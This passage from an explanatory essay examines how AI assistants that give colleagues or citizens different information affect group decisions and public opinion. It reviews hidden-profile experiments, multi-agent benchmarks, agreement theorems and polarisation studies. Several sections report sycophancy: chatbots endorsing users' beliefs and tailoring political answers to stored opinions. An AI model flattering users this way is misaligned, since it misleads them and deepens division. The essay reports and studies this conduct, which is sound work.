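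Li and colleagues also tried milder measures with GPT-4.1 on three tasks. Telling the agents that their information differed raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. On the set of 18 tasks, a fixed procedure raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 80.0%, although nobody had told the agents that their information differed. For two rounds, each agent had to give one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong, then sum up the evidence before voting.

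These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may pool information better without help. But even a more capable model can't use a fact it hasn't received. Han tested this with a puzzle that had 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards. Several small models each read some of the cards and recorded the clues in a common table, and a final model used the table to choose the answer. The system was right 26% of the time when three readers held two cards each, 96% when three readers held four each, and 100% when four readers covered all 16 cards. A similar system built on a small model outscored a much larger model that had no common table by 58 percentage points.

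However, groups of models are a poor substitute for groups of people. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replaced each person in real groups that had discussed a logic puzzle with an agent that started from that person's answer. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51.1% ended in full agreement. The agents did so in 85.2% or 95.6% of cases, depending on the model's mode. When Shao disguised the puzzle, the agents in the mode with more agreement mostly agreed on wrong answers.

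### People with an assistant each

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested assistants with human groups on a hidden profile task. They asked 138 groups of three strangers to discuss three candidates for a faculty job by text chat and choose the best one. Each person saw four facts about every candidate that the others also saw, and two that the others did not see.

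A third of the groups had no AI helper. In another third, each member had a helper whose messages only they could see. The remaining groups had one helper that wrote to everyone. After each new message, the software sent a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a counterargument if it judged that one would be useful enough.

Without help, 32.6% of groups agreed on the right candidate, even though all participants had passed a check that they understood others might have different information and, unlike Stasser and Titus's students, could consult their own facts throughout. With either kind of helper, 56.5% did. According to Córdova and colleagues, an earlier experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), found that AI facilitation led groups to share more information but didn't reliably improve their decisions.

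Groups with private helpers and groups with a shared helper did equally well, with 26 of 46 making the correct decision in each case. Private messages can apparently differ from person to person without harming a group's decision. But the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference, and results did differ on other measures. Groups with a shared helper revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate. Those with private helpers revealed 1.9, not reliably more than the 1.7 in groups without help. People also rated the shared helper more highly, and one participant disliked that the private helper "had different responses for every group member."

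None of these helpers could see the facts about the candidates. They followed the conversation and tried to improve it, whereas the assistant in the launch example gives each person different facts. A direct test of the launch example would give each member of a human team an assistant that draws on a different set of documents, then see what the team decides. A search found no such experiments. For now, the case that such assistants would cause hidden-profile failures rests on combining two findings: assistants can give people different facts, and people with different facts often fail to pool them.

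### When each person's assistant acts for them

Assistants may also negotiate and make bookings for people, which divides the information among the assistants themselves. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served all the users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The 77 scenarios, in which simulated users each had their own goal, covered four situations: researchers sharing a budget for AI computing, programmers trying to get their code into a release, patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups sharing a food order or a booking.

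The table shows results for Claude Opus 5. In the clinic, success means the urgent patient gets an appointment in time and the patient who loses a slot gets a new one. The other two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible value.

| Situation | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can message each other |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% |
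| Clinic, each patient's facts in one call | 83.3% | 71.1% |
| Clinic, each patient's facts spread over several calls | 84.6% | 70.2% |

In the shared orders and bookings, the single agent met a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

The clinic with each patient's facts spread over several calls comes closest to a hidden profile, because different agents may hear different reasons why a patient is urgent. Spreading the facts made little difference to Opus 5 teams, which were well behind the single agent either way. GPT-5.6 Sol teams trailed the single agent by 4 points when each patient's facts came in one call, but by almost 36 points when the facts were spread over several.

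Information often reached an agent that then failed to act on it. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's teams failed to book a patient with scattered facts in time, at least one agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end. Extra instructions, such as to insist on a same-day appointment and to act on information from other callers, raised these teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent's rate was 84.3%, but it had not received the extra instructions.

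In the shared orders and bookings, agents often acted before reading the user's request. Someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate from 45.5% to 73.1%.

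As on Hutchins's ship, being able to see others' work was sometimes more useful than talking. The clinic's agents shared patient notes and a calendar. Opus 5's teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases with only these, and in 69.5% when they could also message each other. In the computing scenarios, which had no such notes, teams that couldn't message achieved only 7% of the possible value.

*Worse Together* measured how well agents divided limited resources among people who wanted different things. But Ana, Ben and Chloe all want a successful launch, and they have to reach a decision themselves. The single agent also had the advantage of seeing everyone's requests, which few companies would allow. For the launch, that would mean an assistant with access to all four documents.

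### Could an assistant point to the person who knows?

An assistant that can't tell Ben about the budget freeze might still be able to tell him to speak to Chloe. It would act as the team's transactive memory, keeping track of who knows what and leaving people to share the facts themselves. This might help, because groups coordinate better when members know who has access to which expertise, according to Han's summary of the research on transactive memory. Such a referral would also be more specific than the warnings that failed to help most of Stasser and Titus's groups, because it would give Ben a person to ask and a subject to ask about.

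The assistant would need to keep track of who holds which information, which has proved difficult for assistants. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues*, created a year of group chats for five projects at an invented company with 170 employees, and asked AI systems 2,400 questions about them. Some questions required several steps, such as identifying who was in charge of one task and then what that person did next. Accuracy on these was only 26%, even when the system was given the relevant messages.

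One of their examples shows how a pointer could go wrong. A developer who defined a data format has written just over ten messages about it, while a colleague who only uses it has written more than thirty. An assistant that sends people to whoever mentions a subject most often would pick the wrong developer. In the launch example, it might send Ben to a colleague in sales who writes about the budget every day but has never heard of the freeze.

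A pointer can also reveal part of what it is meant to protect. Suppose Ben again thinks there is a 30% chance of a budget problem, and the assistant mentions Chloe only when it finds a relevant document that he can't open. If it mentions her 90% of the time when there is a problem and 20% of the time when there isn't, its suggestion should raise his estimate to about 66% (0.3 × 0.9, divided by 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2), even though he hasn't read the memo.

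The assistant could avoid this by basing its pointers on people's jobs instead of on restricted documents. It would then tell everyone who asks about a launch to check with finance, whether or not there is a freeze, so Ben's estimate would stay at 30%. But he would have no more reason to check with finance when there is a freeze than when there isn't.

The assistant could instead contact Chloe, tell her that Ben is planning for 1 March, and ask whether she wants to speak to him. Chloe knows what the memo means for the launch and may have the authority to tell him about it, so the decision to disclose would be hers. The drawback is that she would learn what Ben had asked in a private chat.

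## Can people repair the split by comparing answers?

Ana, Ben and Chloe can ask each other what the assistant told them, without waiting for it to put them in touch. The quickest way is to compare conclusions, a kind of exchange economists have studied for fifty years. Under ideal conditions, two people can reach agreement this way without ever describing their evidence, but the answer they agree on can still be wrong or useless.

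### Why ideal reasoners can't agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people with the same prior, meaning they would give every possibility the same probability if neither had private information. Each then learns something different and revises their probabilities. Aumann proved that if their revised probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, however much their evidence differs.

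The proof uses the states collected in the test for common knowledge described earlier. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ana gives a successful launch a 70% chance. Her partition divides the collected states into groups, and she must give the launch 70% in every group, so the average over all the collected states is also 70%. If it is also common knowledge that Ben's figure is 40%, the average must be 40% by the same reasoning. But because they share a prior, the average can have only one value, so their figures can't differ.

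Aumann illustrates this with a coin that may be weighted. Two people consider every possible weighting equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Two people can know each other's opinions and still disagree. Aumann shows this with an example that also works for the launch. Suppose the product has a fault in one of four parts, all equally likely, and only faults in parts 1 and 4 are quick to repair. Ana's test shows whether the fault is in the first two parts or the last two. Ben would hear from customers if it were in part 4, but he can't tell the other three apart. Each knows what kind of information the other gets.

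The fault is in part 1. Ana has narrowed it down to parts 1 and 2, so she gives a quick repair a 50% chance. Ben has narrowed it down to parts 1, 2 and 3, so he gives it 33%. Ana knows Ben's opinion, because he would say 33% whether the fault was in part 1 or part 2. Ben knows hers, because her test always leaves two possible parts, one quick to repair and one slow. They disagree even though each knows the other's opinion. Ben's opinion is not common knowledge, because he can't rule out part 3, and if the fault were there, Ana wouldn't know whether he was at 33% or certain of a quick repair.

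### How stating opinions leads to agreement

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how two such people can reach agreement by taking turns stating their current probabilities and revising them. In the example, this takes three statements.

| Speaker | Chance of a quick repair | What the listener learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 33% | Nothing new, because Ana has already ruled out part 4 |
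| Ana | 50% | The fault isn't in part 3 |
| Ben | 50% | They now agree |

Ben can rule out part 3 because Ana hasn't changed her mind. If the fault were there, her test would have left parts 3 and 4, and she could have ruled out part 4 from his answer of 33%. She would then have known that the repair was slow and said 0%.

The process has to end because the number of possibilities to rule out is finite. Once statements rule out nothing more, both opinions are common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

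Agreement can take many rounds, though, and people may seem to reach it too early. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed cases in which two people repeat the same conflicting opinions for any number of rounds, then suddenly agree. Their later paper, *Rational Dialogues* (2023), gives a case in which two people both say 25%, both say it again, and then both say 75%. Each repetition ruled out some possibilities, and if they had stopped when their answers first matched, they would have settled on the wrong number.

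Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, calculated how long such a conversation needs to be. If two people want at most a chance δ of ending up more than ε apart, they need no more than

1 / (δε²)

messages. To have a 75% chance of agreeing to within 25 percentage points, 64 messages are enough, and to have a 90% chance of agreeing to within 10 points, 1,000 are enough. These limits don't depend on how much the two people know.

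### Which assumptions fail for users of an assistant

Colleagues rarely reach agreement in this way, because they don't meet the theorem's conditions.

| Assumption | Does it hold for Ana and Ben? |
|---|---|
| They have the same prior | Doubtful: an engineer and a salesman may start with different ideas of how often launches fail |
| They revise their beliefs correctly | Often not |
| They report their opinions honestly and trust each other's reports | Usually, between colleagues |
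| Each knows what kinds of information the other might have received | No |
| They mean the same thing by the same words | Not always |
| They continue until their opinions are common knowledge | Rarely: most people would compare answers once |

People revise their beliefs much less than ideal reasoners would. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. If both were ideal reasoners, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90% on average, but most people would be pleased if a friend moved to 15%. The students in Faulmüller and colleagues' experiment were also far from this ideal, as they mostly kept their first choice after reading every fact.

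For users of an assistant, the most serious failure is that they don't know what the others might have been shown. Aaronson points out that messages are useless without this knowledge, because people can't work out what a message implies. In theory, the problem disappears if a full description of each possible state includes what everyone has learned. Aumann shows what that would require. Suppose two people each toss the weighted coin four times, and neither knows how many tosses the other had. One gets three heads and reports 2/3, and the other gets one head and reports 1/3. They could have reported the same numbers after one toss each, so each may give more weight to their own tosses. Aumann's result implies that they will still agree eventually, but only if they start with the same beliefs about how many tosses each might get and keep revising their estimates.

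Ana and Ben are in a harder position. If Ben says that a March launch looks 70% likely, Ana can't tell whether his assistant drew on one file or thirty, or was following a note about his hopes for March. She and Ben have no agreed starting point for guessing. They may still disagree after comparing answers, even if both are reasonable.

### When agreement hides the answer

Even ideal reasoners can agree and still miss what they could have learned by sharing their evidence. Suppose two users each see the result of a different fair coin flip, and each estimates the chance that the two coins match. Each user knows the other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so both say 50%. They agree, and repeating their estimates would not change them. But if either said which side their coin showed, the other would know for certain whether the coins match.

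Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, use this example to ask when agreement can be trusted. Their answer depends on whether the two people's facts are substitutes or complements. Facts are substitutes if each is less useful to someone who already knows the other, as with two summaries of the same test report, and complements if each is more useful. The coins are complements because seeing one doesn't improve a guess about whether they match, but seeing both gives the answer. Frongillo and colleagues prove that two people who nearly agree are also close to the answer they would reach by sharing everything, provided their facts are substitutes in a strict sense that must also hold after any partial exchange of information.

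The failed test and the budget freeze are complements, because they rule out 1 March only when combined. Ana and Chloe both favour that date, so if they compare only their conclusions, they find that they agree and feel reassured. If they compare what they each know, Ana mentions the failed test, Chloe mentions the freeze, and they can see that 1 March won't work.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that cases like the two coins are rare in their model. If the probabilities are chosen at random, one exchange of opinions almost always gives both people the answer they would have reached by sharing their information directly. For example, if the coins were slightly unfair and landed heads 51% of the time, a user who saw heads would put the chance of a match at 51% and one who saw tails would put it at 49%, so each could work out the other's coin from their answer.

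This offers limited reassurance because it relies on people stating exact probabilities and others decoding them. People who put the chance at 49% and people who put it at 51% will all say "about even." An assistant's "yes, you can launch" gives even less information. The more people round off their conclusions, the more they need to compare the sources behind them.

### When one source counts twice

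Comparing conclusions can also make people too confident. Suppose Ana and Ben both start out thinking a 1 March launch has a 50% chance. The launch plan is three times as likely to exist if the launch will happen that day as if it won't, so anyone who reads it should raise the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%.

Ana's and Ben's assistants both draw on the plan and tell them that the launch is set for 1 March. If Ana and Ben treat these answers as independent, they count the plan's evidence twice and get odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. Adding Chloe's answer raises the odds to 27 to 1, or about 96%. But all three answers come from the same plan, so the right figure is still 75%.

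In *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), readers made a similar mistake. They read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. Some read one article on each side. Others read four favourable articles and one unfavourable one, and the four favourable articles cited either four different experts or the same one. A later experiment used the same design with reports of a bear at a school, which cited students instead of experts. The table shows how much more confident readers of four articles on one side were than readers of one article on each side, on a scale from 0 to 100.

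| Sources behind the four articles | Japan's economy | Bear at a school |
|---|---|---|
| Four different people | +15 points | +23 points |
| One person | +13 points | +4 points |

For the economy, citing one expert four times persuaded readers almost as well as citing four experts. Readers generally remembered which experts the articles had cited, so forgetting doesn't explain the result. They were much better at discounting the repetition in the bear example, perhaps because all four reports so plainly described one student's sighting. With the economy, readers may have assumed that the journalists had all picked the same expert for a good reason.

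The effect is not well settled. FORRT's *The Illusion of Consensus*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, and it failed. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, found that the effect depends on the number of repetitions. They showed participants fictional social media posts about genetically modified crops. The first few posts raised confidence about equally whether they cited different experts or the same one. As the number of supporting posts rose to ten, citing new experts kept raising confidence, but citing the same expert again did not. People can therefore learn to discount repetition, but three colleagues comparing three answers may not see enough repetition to start doing so.

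*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a related mistake in an experiment with AI advice. People received a recommendation from an AI system, and some also saw the two outputs behind it, each based on a different kind of input. The researchers made the recommendation right 75% of the time whether the outputs agreed or conflicted, so agreement was no evidence that it was correct. Yet people followed the advice more often when they saw the outputs agree, and they caught fewer of the system's errors. In the experiment one person saw both outputs, whereas Ana and Ben would each bring one answer to a conversation, but they could easily make the same inference. Their answers also come from a single model, as the two outputs did, so they may share its mistakes even when they are based on different documents.

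Users can also double-count their own beliefs. If the assistant repeats Ben's old claim that engineering had fixed the fault, he may take it as confirmation. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker whose evidence overlaps with an AI's. In this model, a more capable AI can make the worker less accurate if she ignores the overlap. Some distrust of the AI may then help, because it offsets the double counting.

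Asking "What is your answer based on?" would help with both problems. Ana and Chloe would learn that their matching conclusions rest on different documents, and Ana and Ben would learn that theirs rest on the same one. Permissions may stop people from answering fully, but a colleague learns more from even "a finance memo I can't share" than from another "yes."

### When people use the same word differently

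Comparing answers won't help much if people misunderstand each other's words. Suppose the assistant tells both Ana and Ben that the product will be "ready" in March. In Ana's conversation, the word means that the product will have passed its tests, and in Ben's it means that customers will be able to order it. When they compare answers, they find the same word and don't notice that they expect different things.

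In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use the term "ambiguity collapse" for a model settling on one meaning of a word that has several legitimate ones, without the discussion through which people would normally work out what they mean. They give the hypothetical example of a model that interprets "equality" as applying the same rules to everyone for one user, and as equality of opportunity for another. The two users may then believe that they agree about equality while drawing incompatible conclusions from it.

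Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue for this effect but don't measure it. They call their contribution "conceptual and diagnostic," and their equality case is hypothetical. They cite evidence that models can disagree over such terms. In one study, several models applied the same broadly worded rules to the same scenarios, and for a rule about humanity's benefit they disagreed in 85% of the scenarios. But the study compared different models. It didn't test whether one model changes its interpretation from user to user, or whether users then misunderstand each other.

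Gur-Arieh and colleagues also warn of the opposite risk, that models will interpret contested words the same way for everyone and crowd out other meanings. That would be a loss for public debate but would make this misunderstanding less likely. Which happens more often is an open question.

The logic of the argument is sound, however. In *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs*, Halpern and Kets (2012) proved that Aumann's theorem can fail when people interpret words differently, even if they have the same prior. Their simplest example has only one possible state of the world, so nobody is uncertain about anything. One person understands a sentence in a way that makes it true in that state, and the other understands it in a way that makes it false. If both know about the two meanings, they can keep judging the sentence differently, and all of this can be common knowledge. If neither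 has thought of the other meaning, each believes that everyone shares their view, which Halpern and Kets call "a rather common situation."

They also show that small ambiguities do limited damage. If there is at most a 5% chance that the two interpretations give different verdicts in the true state, two people who know about the ambiguity can't have common knowledge that their probabilities differ by more than 5 points. The danger for Ana and Ben is a word like "ready," which could easily be true in one sense and false in another in the weeks before a launch.

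### Who would think to compare?

All of these repairs begin with a conversation, and people need a reason to start one. Comparing every answer would use up much of the time the assistant saves. Suppose Ben values the time it takes to compare answers at 0.3, and comparing would spare him the loss of 6 from a failed launch if there is an important difference. Comparing is worthwhile if he thinks the chance of such a difference is above 5% (0.3 divided by 6). If he believes the assistant tells everyone the same thing, he might put the chance at 1% and carry on without comparing, even if the true figure is 50%.

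He has little to correct that belief, because his answer seems complete, much as one side's arguments seemed complete to readers in the school merger experiment. Nobody seems to have measured how often colleagues compare an assistant's answers on their own initiative, so it isn't clear how often this stops them from comparing. A notice from the assistant might give Ben a reason to ask.

Ana and Ben may also discover a difference by accident, for instance if one mentions a "yes" and the other a "no." But when their conclusions match, as with the two coins, a chance remark gives them no reason to look further. If Ben happens to hear that Chloe's assistant also said yes to 1 March, he will probably feel surer of the date and be less inclined to ask her about the budget.

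## Do assistants divide the public or bring it closer together?

Ana, Ben and Chloe can compare their answers over lunch, but a voter who asks an assistant about immigration can't compare answers with millions of other voters. A large public therefore depends much more than a small group on what its sources have in common. For about thirty years, people have worried that personalised media leave the public with less in common. Some now argue that AI assistants draw people back together.

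### The fear of division

*Electronic Communities* (Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, 1997) used a simple model to show how the internet could separate people while connecting them. People have time for a limited number of contacts. When distance limits their choice, they talk to whoever is nearby, but once they can reach anyone, they can spend that time with people who share their interests.

In one example, twelve people with three kinds of knowledge start in small, mixed local groups. When everyone can reach everyone else and prefers their own kind, they regroup into three separate communities. The average similarity between what any two people can learn from their contacts falls from 0.77 to 0.27, where 1 means identical. An index of how separate the communities are rises from 0.35 to 1, its maximum. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson didn't think this separation was inevitable. It happens only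 if people prefer a narrower mix than the one around them, and people who prefer variety could use the same technology to find it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried about what this would do to democracy. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Internet*, he thinks citizens need encounters they didn't choose and "shared communications experiences that unify people across differences." Newspapers and broadcasters used to provide both. The sociologist Ronald Jacobs replied that the web had its own general-interest publishers, since Yahoo, AOL and MSN each reached more than 45% of the internet audience in March 2001.

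In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser shifted attention from people's choices to software that chooses for them. He described two friends who searched Google for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill. One got information for investors and the other got news about the spill. Pariser said that each person is alone in their bubble, can't see it and never chose to enter it. Later researchers mostly studied whether people still saw opposing views. Few tested for epistemic fragmentation, which is closer to the isolation and invisible filtering that Pariser described.

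### What measurement found

Hannak and colleagues measured how much Google personalises its results in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013). They had 200 people run the same searches from their own accounts, then compared the results with those of new accounts with no history. Two new accounts sometimes got different results too, so they subtracted that difference. On average, 11.7% of results differed because of personalisation. In further tests with artificial accounts, location and being logged in had measurable effects, but search history didn't.

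For *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018), Robertson and colleagues collected search pages from 187 people after Donald Trump's first inauguration. They found little evidence of a filter bubble. The political lean of the results varied with the search query and with their position on the page.

In 2023, academics working with Meta published experiments run on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. For three months, Guess and colleagues gave some users of both platforms a chronological feed instead of one ranked by an algorithm. Nyhan and colleagues reduced the content that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. Both changes altered what people saw, but neither had a detectable effect on how polarised they were. Critics later pointed out that Facebook had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the election, so the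 ranked feed in the comparison wasn't its usual one.

Platformer's *Three social media narratives we can probably retire* cites a review of the research as a reason to worry less about filter bubbles. That may be slightly too reassuring. In an experiment described in Scientific American, changing people's feeds affected how sad and angry they felt while scrolling, although it isn't clear how long the effects last.

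Hannak and colleagues' method, which amounts to B − W, can also be used on assistants, but the small effects they found in Google's results from 2013 are weak evidence about assistants today. Google was ranking pages that other people had written, and it made little use of a person's history. An assistant with memory reads a description of its user and writes new text. In Hagar's experiment, one remembered sentence changed which publishers a model cited first.

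The Facebook and Instagram experiments suggest that seeing different information doesn't necessarily lead people to different opinions soon afterwards. They don't show whether people can tell what others have seen, since a user whose opinions stay the same for three months may still not know what is in a neighbour's feed.

### The case that assistants bring people together

In 2026 the philosopher Dan Williams and the journalists Dylan Matthews and John Burn-Murdoch argued that chatbots would pull public opinion in the opposite direction from social media. Williams's essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* calls language models "a technocratising force", and Roper (2026) quotes the phrase with approval in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts to the masses and that language models move it back. According to Hvylya,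 he also thinks social media helped populists by exposing voters to widely held opinions that elites had kept out and by making supporters easier to mobilise.

In *Pro-social media*, Matthews distinguishes media that make a population's views of the world diverge from media that make them converge. The printing press made views diverge, partly because it let scholars compare texts side by side and find contradictions. American network television had the opposite effect. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three newscasts, which relied on the same official sources.

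Matthews expects language models to resemble the newscasts because companies train them on very similar collections of text. His example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. After a federal immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, people on X asked Grok whether she had tried to run the agent over. Grok said she hadn't, which displeased many conservatives in the discussion. Matthews reports that rival companies' models gave similar answers.

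AI companies also have a commercial reason to provide accurate answers. Social media companies earn more when people keep scrolling, but Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, points out that AI companies' most important customers are businesses. Lawyers and bankers need accurate answers, and the public gets much the same models. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and in a survey that Kotran cites, 42% of American adults said they used chatbots to search for information.

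Experiments with people give this view some support. Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots raised people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the web did. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 44% of participants said that talking to a model about American political issues had changed their views. The six models tested had very similar effects on beliefs, so people who use different companies' assistants might still move in the same direction.

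### What Burn-Murdoch's simulation assumed

Burn-Murdoch presented quantitative evidence for the argument in a Financial Times article of 28 March 2026. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes that he used data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), describes the design. Burn-Murdoch used language models to simulate users, giving half of them political beliefs taken from survey data and the other half none. The simulated users then discussed political subjects with the main chatbots. Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average of the user's starting position (80%) and the chatbot's response (20%). He concluded that chatbots nudge people towards "more moderate and expert-aligned stances".

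To see what this formula can and can't show, suppose two users start at −10 and 10 on a political scale, 20 points apart.

| Chatbot's answers to the two users | Their new positions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −8 and 8 | 16 |
| −5 and 5 | −9 and 9 | 18 |
| −10 and 10 | −10 and 10 | 20 |
| −15 and 15 | −11 and 11 | 22 |

The averaging formula always brings two users closer together if the chatbot gives them the same answer. It leaves their opinions unchanged if the chatbot repeats each user's opinion, and moves them apart if the chatbot takes each opinion further. So the useful finding is where the chatbots' answers fell, and the averaging adds an assumption about how much people listen.

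Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% weight is arbitrary. Burn-Murdoch took it from a study of models that researchers had told to persuade people, and most chatbots have no such instruction. This is a fair criticism of the size of the effect, but users would still move in the same direction with a weight of 10% or 5%. Rosen-Birch's other main objection, that chatbots tend to agree with their users, is more serious because sycophancy could change the direction. He also doubts that a language model can stand in for a person whom another model is trying to persuade.

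Memory makes the second objection stronger. An assistant with no information about its users can only give answers like those in the table's first row until they reveal their opinions, but one that has stored those opinions can give answers like those in the lower rows from the start. Matthews allows for this, since he claims that models behave "basically the same way for everyone" only until users prompt them or give them context. He thought that few people gave them much. But ChatGPT now writes most of its notes about users without being asked, so people can supply a great deal of context without meaning to.

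### The case that they divide people

In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel respond to the convergence argument with "We want this to be true." One reason to doubt it is that users tend to prefer sycophantic assistants, which gives companies an incentive to build them regardless of what their business customers want. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which such chatbots endorsed users' beliefs and opinions almost 50% more often than other people did.

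Companies may also offer political tailoring openly. In August 2025, CNBC reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted ChatGPT to be fairly central politically by default, but thought users should be able to "push it pretty far", so that someone who asked for a very "woke" assistant would get one. A user who requests a political slant has chosen it, unlike the people in Pariser's bubbles. But if the user tells friends what "ChatGPT says", the friends may assume the answer came from the default version. Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* describes a similar outcome, in which people pick whole models that suit their opinions.

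Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT would tailor its answers to a user's politics without being asked. Through either its memory or its standing instructions, they gave it four opinions typical of a Republican or a Democrat, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. In new chats, they asked eight questions on other subjects. ChatGPT's answers were more often about the "economy" and things "local" when it had been given Republican opinions, and about "democracy" and things "global" when it had been given Democratic ones. Its answers to a user with no stated views were most like those it gave when the Democratic opinions were in its standing instructions. With so few questions, chance may explain some of the differences. But *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which used 450 political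 dilemmas, also reports that models change their stance when users disclose who they are and what they think.

The best evidence of division outside the laboratory comes from Reddit. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analysed millions of comments in the site's largest political forum, from before and after ChatGPT's release. It scored each comment by comparing its phrases with those each party used in Congress. After the release, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative. The average change was large enough to move a typical commenter into the most extreme 30% of their own side.

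Comments probably written with a language model tended to echo the post they answered. This softened the disagreement when the post came from the other side and reinforced the shared view when it came from the commenter's own side. The second effect was much stronger. But comments also became less hostile and less toxic, including those that people had apparently written themselves.

Wang and colleagues couldn't see who had used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from signs such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. They also measured what people posted, which may differ from what they believed. ChatGPT's formal prose might contain more phrases that politicians use than an ordinary Reddit comment does, which could make the same opinion look more partisan. The rise was concentrated among less active users, who showed the strongest signs of using a language model. This fits both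 Wang and colleagues' explanation and the formal-prose one.

The Reddit result is compatible with the experiments on conspiracy theories and political knowledge. People in those experiments were trying to find something out or defending a belief against a model that argued back, whereas people on Reddit were probably asking for help with a reply. The same assistant could correct someone's facts in one conversation and sharpen their partisan comment in another. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that chatbot conversations which defied partisans' expectations narrowed the gap between their feelings towards the two sides, mainly because they felt colder towards their own. Their positions on the issues didn't change.

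### Do assistants narrow what everyone sees?

If assistants do bring people together, the understanding they share might be less complete. Matthews concedes that network television had this fault. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. Under the audience rule, Ana, Ben and Chloe would similarly agree about the launch without hearing any warning.

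*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Copenhagen, measured how many different claims 27 AI systems make about the world. The researchers asked each system about 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons, the Falklands War and K-pop, with 200 differently worded prompts per topic. A language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and software grouped claims with the same meaning.

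Wright and colleagues then calculated a score that ecologists use for the diversity of species:

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If a system makes four different claims equally often, its score is 4. If one claim makes up 70% of the total and the other three 10% each, the score is about 2.6, because the rarer claims add little variety.

The top 40 Google results for each topic, scored for comparison, had an average diversity score of 3,110. GPT-5, the most diverse of the 27 systems, averaged 2,621, so search was at least 18.7% more diverse than any of them. Letting a model retrieve web pages before answering raised its score considerably. Smaller models were more diverse than larger ones, possibly because larger models memorise more and repeat it. For five of the eight countries examined, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia better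 than the local-language Wikipedia.

In the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), Dustin Wright says that people largely get "the same information over and over again". But the study also found that diversity had risen over three years in every family of models except Qwen. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer systems may have closed some of the gap. The comparison with search also concerns what the public as a whole could find. Hardly anyone reads 40 pages about the Falklands War, and someone who would have read only one might learn more from a chatbot. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot's effect depends on what its users would have done without it.

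The systems in this study received no user context, so the results describe answers before personalisation. The score also doesn't measure how claims are divided among users. Suppose Ana's and Ben's answers contain four equally common claims between them. The combined score is 4 whether each person gets all four claims or Ana gets two and Ben gets the other two. Scoring each person's answers separately would distinguish these cases, because each person would score 4 in the first and 2 in the second.

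### When separation helps

Some researchers think that telling different users different things can counter the narrowing of views. One reason comes from the philosopher Kevin Zollman, who showed in 2007 that a community of scientists can be more likely to reach the truth if its members communicate less.

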